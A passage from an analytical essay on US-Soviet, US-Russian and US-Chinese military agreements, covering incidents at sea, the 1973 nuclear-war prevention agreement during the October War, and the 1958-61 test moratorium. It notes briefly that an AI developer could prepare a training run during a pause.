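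Eleven other countries later adapted the agreement for dealings with the Soviet Union or Russia. Griffiths finds that most of them wanted the compulsory yearly meeting as well as the safety rules. But the American and Russian navies have at times gone several years without meeting, though they did meet in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Winkler expected no celebration of the agreement's fiftieth anniversary that May, but thought the agreement was worth keeping for exactly such times.

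### The Black Sea bumping of 1988

On 12 February 1988 two American warships, the cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron*, entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The United States claimed a right of innocent passage, under which a ship may cross another country's waters if it does nothing to threaten that country. Soviet rules of 1983 allowed foreign warships to do this only in certain areas, none of them in the Black Sea.

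The Soviet frigate *Bezzavetny* warned the *Yorktown* by radio that it would strike if the cruiser did not leave. Several minutes later it hit the cruiser, and a smaller Soviet ship bumped the *Caron*. The damage was minor, but the frigate's bow struck two missile canisters on the *Yorktown*.

The 1972 rules were of limited use here. They apply on and over the high seas and do not settle where a warship may go in territorial waters. They are also meant mainly to prevent recklessness and misunderstanding by crews, but both governments had ordered their ships' actions off Crimea. Griffiths argues that each side still understood the other's intentions because the captains could talk directly. That is a fair point, but ships can do this on an ordinary international radio channel without any such agreement.

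The yearly review was more clearly useful. Four months after the bumping, admirals from both navies discussed it frankly, with foreign ministry advisers present, and made recommendations to their governments. About a year later, the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint interpretation of the law on innocent passage. Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West must have helped. The admirals could not have settled the law themselves, but they could establish what had happened and tell their governments what a workable solution would need. The old disagreement over fixed distances remained.

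### The 1998 agreement with China

The American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Its nine articles, published in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), create yearly meetings, expert working groups, and special meetings if both sides want them. They contain no rules for ships or aircraft. The 1972 agreement has rules on signals between ships and avoiding accidents, but the 1998 agreement lists these only as suggested topics for discussion, and both sides must agree on each agenda.

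Under the 1998 agreement, the two sides also keep the details of their talks private and give outsiders only an agreed summary. So privacy alone can't explain why the American–Soviet reviews worked better.

The first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held them until the American ambassador sent a letter expressing regret. Before the collision the Chinese pilot had communicated only by hand signals, which the Americans did not understand.

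Griffiths concludes that the 1998 agreement did nothing to prevent or resolve the crisis. He argues that an arrangement closer to the 1972 one would have given the pilots agreed radio frequencies and codes, and the two militaries an established way to exchange urgent messages. Afterwards, officers could have worked out in private what went wrong. He accepts that good flying and existing procedures could also have prevented the collision, which he blames on an error by the Chinese pilot. A pilot who ignored those procedures might have ignored new rules as well, so the stronger argument for the 1972 model is that it could have helped the two sides after the crash.

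*U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) reports that the Bush administration reviewed military contacts sceptically in 2001 and resumed them cautiously. The two militaries held a three-day meeting under the agreement in April 2002. The Office of International Information Programs (2002), which distributed the American statement, described it as the third annual meeting, although the agreement had been signed more than four years earlier.

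In March 2009 Chinese vessels and aircraft confronted the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*. They shone lights on its bridge at night, flew low over it and manoeuvred close by. The 1972 agreement bans shining lights on a ship's bridge and restricts the other two acts, but no such rules bound China. The same rules would not have covered all the vessels anyway, since some were fishing boats that appeared to be acting under official direction. The 1973 protocol protects civilian ships from simulated attacks but does not regulate how those ships behave.

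Jones (2019), an American naval officer, wanted the United States and China to replace their 1998 agreement with one modelled on the 1972 agreement. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against this because a Cold War model would harm relations, China has broken too many promises to be a reliable partner, and the international collision regulations already supply the necessary rules. The two countries have also accepted a non-binding code for unplanned encounters at sea, which weakens the case for new rules. However, neither the regulations nor the code requires the two navies to meet every year to discuss breaches.

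The meetings under the 1998 agreement have been easier to interrupt. In August 2022 China's foreign ministry cancelled them in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in April 2024. In 1980 American officials went ahead with their meeting in Moscow partly because they had violations to raise and risked losing the agreement if they stayed away. A government gives up less by skipping a meeting about general safety. The 1998 text also requires only written notice from a party that can't take part. The rules are only part of the explanation, because the American–Russian reviews lapsed at times too, and China may have less need for recognition by the US Navy than the Soviet navy had.

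A working group under the 1998 agreement met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the Chinese military called the talks candid and constructive.

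## The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War

The two navies' rules dealt with acts that a ship's crew could see. The agreement of 22 June 1973 covers relations between the two countries as a whole, and its duty to consult depends on how each government judges the danger. The Soviet Union had first proposed a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons, which was quite different from the final agreement. A war in the Middle East tested the agreement less than four months after it was signed.

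### From a Soviet pledge to an American text

In the spring of 1972 Brezhnev proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Soviet negotiators produced a draft during Nixon's visit to Moscow that May. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained the American objections and refused to put the question before the two leaders.

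One reason was NATO, whose European members faced larger Soviet conventional forces and relied on the American threat to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack. If the United States gave up that threat, the Soviet advantage on the ground would remain. The other reason was China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Nixon had first visited Beijing only in February 1972. A pledge between the two superpowers alone would have protected the Soviet Union from American nuclear weapons while it dealt with China.

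A second Soviet draft followed in the summer. Sir Thomas Brimelow, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, discussed it with Kissinger at the White House on 10 August. The National Security Archive (2021) has published Brimelow's record of the day. The new draft made some provision for both countries' allies but would still have left Moscow freer to act against China.

Kissinger did not want to reject the Soviet proposal outright. He told Brimelow that the administration could be firm when necessary only if people saw that it was ready for détente, the easing of tension with Moscow. He also believed that Soviet negotiators opened with an extreme demand and retreated to their real instructions if the other side stayed calm. If the other side stayed calm again, he thought, there was a chance of talks "in which their teeth could be drawn".

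Kissinger's staff had written two replies, but neither satisfied him. Brimelow therefore spent the middle of the day drafting a third with Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of Kissinger's aides. According to Kissinger, no American official outside the White House knew of the Soviet proposals, so a British diplomat was doing work the State Department would normally do. No other NATO government knew either. The British code-named the business Hullabaloo and kept the name from Kissinger.

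Brimelow's main contribution was to add to the draft a confirmation that the United States would keep its obligations under the United Nations Charter and its other treaties. He hoped this would give European governments less reason to doubt American intentions. Article VI of the final agreement serves the same purpose. Kissinger saw at once that the new draft offered Moscow almost nothing except recognition as one of two superpowers.

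Brimelow would have preferred no agreement. He thought any text the Soviet government might accept was likely to weaken confidence in the American deterrent. But he doubted that anyone could talk the White House out of it, and concluded that Britain should concentrate on making the next American message "as harmless as possible".

The bargaining lasted until the following spring. In May 1973 Kissinger spent four days with Brezhnev at Zavidovo, a hunting estate outside Moscow. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the first meeting was mainly about this agreement, and the two men discussed further limits on missiles only in connection with it. Kissinger stopped in London on his way home. There, according to an account from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, he told Prime Minister Edward Heath that Brezhnev had said Moscow could not much longer "remain indifferent" to the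 Chinese threat.

The original Soviet idea had disappeared by the time of the signing, and the agreement contains no promise not to use nuclear weapons. It makes removing the danger of their use an "objective". The two sides do promise restraint in using force of any kind, both against each other and against every other country, including China.

### The Basic Principles of 1972

Some of the agreement's wording came from the Basic Principles of Relations, which its preamble cites. Nixon and Brezhnev had signed this twelve-point declaration at the Moscow summit on 29 May 1972. In it they undertook to prevent situations that could dangerously worsen their relations, to exercise restraint, and to settle differences peacefully. They also recognised that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims.

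They did not define such an advantage. American officials hoped the principle would limit Soviet support for wars and revolutions in poorer countries. Soviet leaders valued the declaration mostly because it acknowledged that they were now the equals of the United States, and saw no conflict between it and helping their friends abroad. Each government could sign in good faith and still expect behaviour that the other did not intend. The State Department historians Noring, Mabon and colleagues (1985) headed their account of the summit's results "Substantial Achievement Marred by Considerable Confusion".

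### What the articles bind each side to do

The agreement, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, has six substantive articles. Each leaves something important to the judgement of the government applying it.

| Article | Duty, permission or exception | What each government judges for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Act so as to prevent dangerous situations, avoid military confrontations and exclude nuclear war | Which actions achieve this |
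| II | Refrain from threatening or using force against the other party, its allies or other countries | Whether the circumstances "may endanger international peace and security" |
| III | Develop relations with all countries in line with the agreement's purposes | Almost everything |
| IV | Consult at once and make every effort to avert the risk | Whether there appears to be a risk of nuclear war, and what counts as consulting |
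| V | Freedom to inform the United Nations and other governments about consultations | Whom to tell, and when |
| VI | Exceptions for self-defence, the United Nations Charter and obligations to allies | Whether an action falls under an exception |

In Article II, the parties agree only to "proceed from the premise" that each will refrain from force, which is weaker than a plain promise of restraint. Both countries had already accepted a ban on the threat or use of force when they joined the United Nations. Article II added a commitment to each other about third countries, so a Soviet attack on China, for example, could also be a breach of faith with the United States.

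Article IV comes closest to requiring a definite action. The two parties must consult if relations between them, or between one of them and another country, appear to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. They must also consult if a quarrel between other countries might draw either party into a nuclear war, which was the case that fitted the Middle East.

The word "appear" is a problem because Article IV doesn't specify what happens when the danger is apparent to only one government. The article also sets no deadline and doesn't specify what the parties must tell each other or through which channel, whereas the 1971 agreement on accidents named the hotline for urgent messages. Most importantly, Article IV doesn't require either government to consult before acting. A party can move troops or raise the alert level of its forces first, consult afterwards, and still claim to have kept its promise.

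Article V was meant to reassure allies, who might otherwise suspect the superpowers of settling a crisis without them. The official American commentary, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, noted that the United States "of course" applied the clause to its allies. But the article gives allies no right to be told anything, and it covers only the "progress and outcome" of talks that have already begun.

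Article VI preserved the right to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which protected both NATO and the Soviet Union's own commitments. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty of friendship with Egypt in 1971. If Egypt asked for troops, Moscow could argue that sending them was collective self-defence, and Washington could answer that Article II forbade it. The agreement set up no commission to hear such a dispute and no equivalent of the yearly meeting between the navies.

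American officials saw early on that the two sides might interpret the agreement differently. After the signing, Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent Kissinger recommendations about how the Soviet Union was using the agreement. His paper, published by the Office of the Historian, included a message for Moscow that unilateral action could lead to "differences regarding the meaning and purpose of this agreement".

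### The warnings before the October War

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights, territory that Israel had captured in 1967. The Soviet Union armed the attackers and the United States supported Israel.

On 23 June, the day after the signing, Brezhnev had raised the danger in a long conversation with Nixon and Kissinger that began at 10:30 p.m. at Nixon's house in California. He argued that war might break out unless the superpowers pressed for negotiations, and he wanted them to agree on principles, including guarantees that Israel would leave Arab land. Nixon accepted that the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that night. Kissinger noted privately that it was typical of the Soviets to spring the subject on them at the last moment.

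In *The October War and U.S. Policy*, Burr (2003) finds that the Soviet leaders did not yet know that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had decided on war, so Brezhnev could only forecast one. Quandt (2023), who worked on the Middle East for Nixon's National Security Council, judges that Brezhnev tried "ineffectually" to warn against the war. The warning may have failed partly because he combined it with a request for concessions, which made it easy to dismiss as a bargaining move.

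On 3 October Sadat told the Soviet ambassador in Cairo that war was imminent. Moscow now had something definite to report, but it did not pass the warning on to Washington. On 4 October Israel noticed that the Soviet Union was starting to evacuate its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria. Moscow learned the time of the attack only on the morning of 6 October.

Whether this silence broke Article IV depends on whether a war between Egypt, Syria and Israel already appeared likely to draw in the superpowers. Moscow expected its Arab friends to lose, and could have claimed that it foresaw a local disaster with no nuclear risk. It also had a strong reason to keep quiet, because warning the United States would in practice have meant warning Israel, which might then have struck first. If the agreement was meant to make governments betray an ally's secret, it needed to state that duty explicitly,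 but it left the duty to be inferred.

American intelligence saw the evacuation but misread it. Analysts thought a quarrel between Moscow and its Arab clients was a more plausible explanation than a coming attack, because they believed Israel's military strength would deter one. Only the Soviet government could have corrected the mistake.

Late on 5 October, the Americans received a message from the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, about Arab preparations for war, but Kissinger apparently did not see it until the next morning. He then gave a copy to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked Moscow to hold Egypt and Syria back. He also told Israel not to strike first. Kissinger consulted Moscow promptly once he learned the news, but by then the attack was only about two hours away.

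Later that day Kissinger had Moscow's reply read to him again. Dobrynin (1973) wrote in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* that Kissinger reacted emotionally and with "extreme dissatisfaction". Kissinger also accused the Soviet Union of having known in advance that the Arabs would go to war, according to the summary of Dobrynin's record, and he was largely right.

### From the airlifts to the ceasefire

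Both superpowers soon began airlifting arms while complaining about each other. On 9 October Kissinger raised reports that Moscow was appealing to other Arab leaders about the fighting. The next day Dobrynin replied that the complaint surprised his government. On 13 October Kissinger passed on Nixon's regret that they had failed to find a solution in which neither country gained "unilateral advantages", in the words of Dobrynin's record. Nixon was using the language of the Basic Principles, but each government could see its own airlift as restoring a balance and the other's as seeking an advantage.

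The talks became more useful when the fighting turned against Egypt. On 18 October Dobrynin delivered a message from Brezhnev about Soviet consultations with Arab leaders on the terms of a ceasefire. Kissinger flew to Moscow two days later. Relations were still warm enough that Brezhnev ended a letter to Nixon that day with his wife's good wishes to Mrs Nixon (Vorontsov, 1973).

Nixon wanted to go further and have the superpowers enforce a peace settlement together. His instruction shocked Kissinger, who did not follow it. Kissinger and the Soviet leaders instead settled on a ceasefire resolution, which the UN Security Council passed on 22 October. These talks were the closest the two governments came to the joint effort that Article IV describes. But both had good reasons to seek a ceasefire even without the 1973 agreement, since each wanted to avoid a confrontation and Moscow wanted to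 save its clients from defeat.

The ceasefire broke down almost at once. Kissinger stopped in Israel on his way home and gave what Burr calls a "virtual green light" for Israeli violations. Israeli troops kept advancing and trapped Egypt's Third Army near the Suez Canal. Brezhnev now had reason to think that Washington had consulted him in Moscow on the ceasefire and then helped its client Israel take advantage of it.

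### The night of the alert

In a hotline message that reached Washington at 12:36 p.m. on 23 October, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) accused Israel of flagrantly violating the ceasefire. He reminded Nixon that the United States and the Soviet Union had pledged to guarantee it and proposed that they stop the violations together. Nixon replied 34 minutes later that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, but he promised to insist that Israel respect it.

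The next evening Brezhnev sent a much sharper letter, which the White House received at 10 p.m. He proposed that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together, and warned that if the United States would not, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally" (Brezhnev, 1973, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). He had addressed Nixon as "Esteemed Mr. President" the day before, but this letter began with only "Mr. President" and ended by asking for an immediate and clear reply. Kissinger remarked on both details in his memoirs.

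Kissinger was certain that the United States must refuse, and he wanted the refusal to shock Moscow out of acting alone. At 10:20 p.m. he spoke by telephone with Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff. They agreed that the Soviets were exploiting the Watergate scandal, which was destroying Nixon's presidency. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," Kissinger said.

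Senior officials met at 10:40 p.m. without the president. At about 11:30 p.m., according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, they decided to raise American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. By Kissinger's account, Haig had refused to wake Nixon. Nixon, however, wrote that he had asked the two men to plan a firm reaction, because "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert".

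The usual explanation of the alert, shared by the National Security Archive, is that Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted to deter Soviet intervention. The news agency JTA later reported on declassified CIA briefings that suggest another cause, the suspicion that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. Both explanations could be true. If the suspicion did influence the decision, the United States had a clear reason to ask Moscow urgently about the ship under Article IV.

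The officials also drafted a reply in Nixon's name, which went to the Soviet embassy early on 25 October. It turned down the joint force and offered American observers. The text in *Foreign Relations of the United States* includes a warning that unilateral Soviet action would violate the 1972 principles and Article II of the 1973 agreement.

Soviet intelligence had already noticed the alert. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, met at 11:30 a.m. in Moscow (4:30 a.m. in Washington). A Foreign Ministry official who attended described the meeting twenty years later in The Christian Science Monitor. Brezhnev was indignant. He thought his letter had stressed joint action, and asked why the Americans thought he was threatening them.

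Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, thought the Soviet Union should answer mobilisation with mobilisation. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men and have Soviet troops occupy the Golan Heights. Alexei Kosygin and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, opposed sending troops, and even Grechko conceded that the army had made no preparations for immediate action. Then Brezhnev asked, "What about not giving any response to the American nuclear alert?" Most of his colleagues welcomed the idea.

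In Washington, Dobrynin learned of the alert from the radio. He suspected the White House was creating a drama to distract attention from Watergate and Israel's conduct. In a note to Moscow that day, *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (Dobrynin, 1973), he suggested invoking Article IV to ask Nixon why he had put his forces on alert. He wanted to announce the request publicly to counter the American story that firmness had stopped a Soviet intervention.

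Brezhnev's reply of 25 October, which Dobrynin passed to Kissinger, mentioned neither the alert nor the agreement. Brezhnev had sent 70 people to Cairo to observe the ceasefire, and agreed to work with the American observers. Kissinger was plainly pleased and admitted that he had not been completely sure of getting such a response. By 27 October the leaders were using the hotline to discuss food and medicine for the trapped Egyptian army. Nixon promised in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* to take the matter up urgently with Israel.

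### Whether they consulted

Both governments consulted throughout the war in the sense that they stayed in contact, but each withheld what the other most needed to know. Moscow did not tell Washington about the warning Sadat gave it on 3 October, and Washington raised its alert level before replying to Brezhnev or telling him why.

Brezhnev's letter of 24 October shows how little the agreement's text could settle. Moscow saw the letter as a request for joint action, which is close to what Article IV requires, while Washington saw it as a threat to use force, which Article II was supposed to exclude. The letter supports both readings. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* describes how the historian Sergey Radchenko, working from Soviet documents, came to see the Soviet conduct as "simply a case of bad crisis management", a more modest explanation than the attempt to subvert American influence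 that many in Washington had suspected.

Asking Moscow that night might have cleared up some of this. The Soviet general staff had no plan to intervene, and the Politburo had never approved one. Soviet officials might have lied or been evasive, and Kissinger had reason to worry that troops could be in the air while he waited for an answer. But an unexplained alert was also a poor message. Brezhnev took it as a sign that Nixon was nervous, while Dobrynin attributed it to domestic politics. In September 2001, by contrast, Armitage told Moscow the reason for an alert at the same level.

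Washington did not warn its allies about the alert either. Burr describes tense NATO meetings where they complained about this to Donald Rumsfeld, the American ambassador. Article V left Washington free to tell allies about its consultations with Moscow, but it had ordered the alert without consulting Moscow.

It is hard to find a decision that the agreement changed. The official who attended the Politburo meeting attributes Soviet restraint mainly to the army's lack of preparation. He adds that Brezhnev was about to address an international peace congress in Moscow, with more than 3,000 delegates, and did not want to spoil it. Officials in Washington were thinking about Soviet troops and a weakened president. The agreement came up in the reply to Brezhnev and in Dobrynin's proposal, both times to put the other side in the wrong.

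### What the agreement was worth

In his memoir *Years of Upheaval* (1982), Kissinger called the agreement only "marginally useful" and doubted that it had been worth the effort. His judgement deserves some weight because he negotiated the text, but he also had a motive to play down an agreement that had alarmed American allies and had not prevented a nuclear alert four months later.

The political scientist Alexander George made a more general criticism in *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983). He argued that the principles of 1972 and 1973 were so vague that they partly concealed disagreement. Nixon and Brezhnev had accepted the same words without settling what restraint meant in any particular place. George thought that more specific understandings for individual regions and disputes were more likely to guide behaviour.

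The October War supports his view. An understanding about the Middle East could have covered what each superpower would do if its client prepared to attack, or if a ceasefire failed. Brezhnev had asked for something like this in June, but on terms Nixon and Kissinger did not want. Vague principles were easier to agree on because they avoided a dispute over those terms, but the dispute then broke out during the crisis. The vagueness also gave each government grounds to feel cheated when the other acted on its own interpretation of the principles.

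There is still a reasonable case for the agreement. For Washington, its main achievement was to replace a treaty against using nuclear weapons, which could have divided NATO. Flatly refusing such a treaty might have made it harder for Nixon to get other things he wanted from Brezhnev. Kissinger kept the talks going for a year and ended up with a text that left the American deterrent intact. This was a diplomatic success for one side, but it did not in itself make war less likely.

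The provisions on other countries may have had more lasting value. If the Soviet Union had moved towards war with China, Article IV would have obliged it to consult the United States, which could have objected without claiming to be China's ally. That would have made an attack politically harder. No such crisis occurred after 1973, so we cannot tell whether the promise helped prevent one or whether China's weapons and size were enough to deter an attack.

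A more precise trigger would have made breaches easier to identify. For example, if the agreement had required each side to explain any worldwide military alert within an hour, it would have been clear on the morning of 25 October whether Washington had complied. Such a rule would probably have been harder to negotiate, and it would not have covered Moscow's silence on 3 October. The best argument for also keeping a general duty is that a list of specific events always leaves some out.

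Nixon and his successor, Gerald Ford, explored a more specific commitment with Brezhnev. An Office of the Historian editorial note records that Ford and Brezhnev, at Vladivostok in November 1974, discussed a treaty setting out what their countries would do if a third party attacked either of them with nuclear weapons. Nixon had raised the idea at an earlier meeting in Crimea. The two governments never concluded such a treaty.

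## Restraint on weapons without inspection: the 1958–61 test moratorium and the 1991–92 presidential initiatives

In their 1973 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised restraint in very general terms. Their leaders twice made far more specific promises about their own nuclear weapons, by public announcement and without a treaty. Between 1958 and 1961, both countries and Britain stopped testing. The pause ended when the Soviet Union carried out the most powerful series of nuclear tests up to that time. In 1991 and 1992, the two sides took thousands of short-range nuclear weapons out of service, and much of that withdrawal has lasted.

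### How the test moratorium began

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and opposition to testing grew in many countries. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. It had just finished a series, while the United States was about to begin one, so officials in Washington suspected propaganda. The United States went ahead with its tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own that autumn.

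Meanwhile, scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. They concluded that a network of some 180 listening posts would probably detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed negotiations and offered to withhold American tests for one year from their start "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union", as he later recalled in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958).

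In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, Eisenhower described a halt to testing as significant only if it led to more substantial agreements, such as limits on the material used to make bombs. The moratorium was meant to last only until diplomats had written a treaty.

The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. Eisenhower announced on 7 November that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue to refrain from testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing too.

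### Why the inspection talks stalled

Distant sensors can detect a test in the atmosphere, but small underground tests are much harder to identify because their shock waves look like those of a minor earthquake. The United States therefore wanted an international body that would run seismic stations and send inspectors to a limited number of suspicious sites. In *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, Kennedy (1962) still called these inspections the most important part of the system.

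Soon after the talks began, data from American underground tests of October 1958 showed that many more earthquakes would be hard to tell from explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. American physicists then calculated that a state could muffle a blast by setting it off in a very large cavern. Soviet negotiators saw these findings as an excuse for adding demands, and they regarded foreign inspectors as spies. By 1961 the United States was asking for about twenty inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would allow three. They also disagreed about who should staff the listening posts and whether Moscow could veto an inspection.

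Eisenhower tried to get around the problem by proposing partial bans. In April 1959, as the talks resumed after a recess, he wrote in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (Eisenhower, 1959) that a lasting agreement would be an important step towards reducing tension. He was willing to begin with a ban on atmospheric tests alone, but Khrushchev was not. On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed ending tests in every environment where it thought control was already possible. The plan, which Eisenhower (1960) read out in *The President's News Conference*, left out small underground tests.

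The Soviet Union accepted this in March, on condition that all parties also refrain from small tests while scientists improved methods of detecting them. Eisenhower was willing to do this for a limited time. But on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and two weeks later the summit collapsed before the leaders could try to settle their remaining differences. By March 1962 the negotiators had held 353 sessions without agreeing on a treaty.

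### The American promise expires

The one-year American offer was due to run out on 31 October 1959. In August, Eisenhower extended it to the end of December because Khrushchev was about to visit and the talks needed more time. Britain did the same. According to Time magazine, the Soviet Union announced the next day that it would not test again until another country did. This put the responsibility for ending the pause on the United States.

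Eisenhower did not extend the offer again. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* on 29 December, he said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce its intention before doing so. This replaced the promise not to test with a promise to give notice, with no minimum notice period. He also said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

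Reporters and officials wanted to know how quickly the United States could resume testing. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, began writing an answer the next day, and a draft by Bankhardt (1959) mentions inquiries about its readiness and its efforts to improve it. But the United States conducted no tests for another twenty months, although it had not promised to refrain. The Soviet Union also refrained throughout that period, on a condition.

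That condition came into question on 13 February 1960, when France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara. It carried out three more tests by April 1961. France had never joined the moratorium, but it was an American ally in NATO, and the Soviet government complained that the Western side could go on learning from tests while the Soviet Union could not. The arrangement was flawed because the three governments had promised each other to stop testing without settling what would happen if a fourth country began.

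The French tests are still a weak explanation for the Soviet decision to resume testing. France conducted few of them and shared little of its nuclear work with Washington, and the Soviet Union waited more than eighteen months after the first one. Khrushchev had stronger reasons by the summer of 1961. He was confronting the West over Berlin, where the wall went up in August, and his generals and weapon designers wanted to test new warheads.

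### The Soviet tests of September 1961

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and the danger of war over Germany. It set off the first explosion on 1 September. President Kennedy counted more than 40 tests in two months, most of them in the atmosphere, in a broadcast published as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962). Later Russian lists give 59 for the year, with a combined force of more than 80 megatons (80 million tons of TNT). American scientists estimated the largest at 58 megatons. Russian sources have since put it at about 50, which is still the largest human-made explosion.

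A test series like this takes more than a few days to organise. *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a volume in the State Department's collection of documents, includes a discussion in which American officials tried to work out when the preparations had begun. Herbert Scoville of the CIA dated the logistics to the spring of 1961 and the heavy build-up at the Arctic test site to about July. Soviet scientists had been working hard on designs since 1958.

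It is debatable whether the Soviet Union broke a promise by resuming tests. The American promise had expired in 1959, and Moscow had made its own conditional on what other countries did, and France had tested. Kennedy nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of having "callously" broken its moratorium while the West was negotiating in good faith. His complaint about the secrecy is better founded than his complaint about the tests, because Washington had undertaken to announce any resumption, whereas Moscow gave about a day's warning of a programme it had been preparing for months.

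The United States detected the Soviet tests almost immediately without inspectors, but took almost eight months to respond with atmospheric tests of its own. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961, and these began ten days later but were small. He announced preparations for atmospheric tests on 2 November and authorised the series the following March. It began over the Pacific on 25 April 1962.

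### How far the United States fell behind

Kennedy said that the Soviet tests had not in themselves given Moscow nuclear superiority. He was more worried about what Soviet laboratories could do with the data over the next two or three years. More than half of the tests were used to develop new weapons. Fourteen had yields of one megaton or more, which brought the Soviet total in that class to 30, against 20 for the United States. Other explosions at high altitude had shown Soviet scientists how a nuclear blast affects radar and radio, which mattered for missile defence. American scientists had only their 1958 results, which they had already "analyzed and re-analyzed".

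Kennedy said his administration had thoroughly examined keeping American tests ready throughout the moratorium as a precaution, and had found it impossible. He argued that leading scientists will not spend years preparing an experiment that may never happen, and that a large laboratory can't be kept on standby in case another country breaks its word. He thought this was especially true in a free society, where scientists can leave for other work. The Soviet government, by contrast, could order its scientists to carry on and could keep the results of its planning out of the newspapers.

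A moratorium can favour the side that first decides to end it, even if the other side sees the breach at once. The country planning to resume knows the date, so it can design warheads, bring in equipment and arrange its tests so that each builds on the last, all without breaking its promise not to test. The other country starts preparing only after the first explosion. An AI developer could likewise prepare its next training run while keeping a promise to pause training.

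Inspection might not have helped much. The system under discussion in Geneva was meant to detect small, hidden underground tests, but the Soviet tests were announced and enormous. When Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was asked in the discussion with Scoville about a renewed offer to stop atmospheric tests, he worried most that even a test ban treaty would not prevent the Soviet Union from preparing another series. Foreign staff at listening posts inside the Soviet Union might have heard rumours, but the treaty would have given them no right to inspect a weapons laboratory.

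Kennedy drew a different lesson in public. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium", and on another occasion warned that a rival could "prepare in secret, and then test at will".

In January 1963, during new talks on a test ban, Kennedy postponed some underground tests in Nevada. Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, added that the country would stay ready to resume at any time and would not accept another indefinite moratorium. This seems inconsistent with his claim ten months earlier that nobody could keep laboratories on standby. The likely explanation is that this pause was short and the laboratories had just been testing.

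The treaty that followed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not provide for inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from a distance. It also allowed underground testing, so the weapons laboratories still had work. The American military supported the treaty on condition that the United States stayed able to resume atmospheric tests.

The Soviet advantage of 1961 may also have been smaller than Kennedy implied. He had reason to stress the danger because he was defending an unpopular decision to resume atmospheric testing. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note that summer arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans. At a meal afterwards, Khrushchev rebuked him at length in front of the other guests and told him to leave politics to the politicians.

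### What Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised

Thirty years later, both governments had weapons they wanted to get rid of. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. They held him in Crimea for three days and took away his nuclear briefcase. The coup failed, but the Soviet republics began to declare independence, and several of them had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory.

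President George H. W. Bush announced his response on 27 September. Susan Koch finds in her policy brief *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that only two parts of his plan required reciprocity, the proposals for American–Soviet dialogue and for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty on long-range weapons. The United States would carry out the rest whatever Moscow did. Senior Soviet and allied leaders learned of the plan only hours before the speech, which left no time for bargaining.

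Gorbachev answered eight days later, on 5 October. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December, Boris Yeltsin confirmed his promises on behalf of Russia and added to them in January 1992. Together, the statements covered most types of short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapon:

| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for short-range land missiles | Withdraw and destroy all | Withdraw and destroy all, along with nuclear land mines |
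| Warheads for anti-aircraft missiles | No promise | Withdraw from the forces and destroy half |
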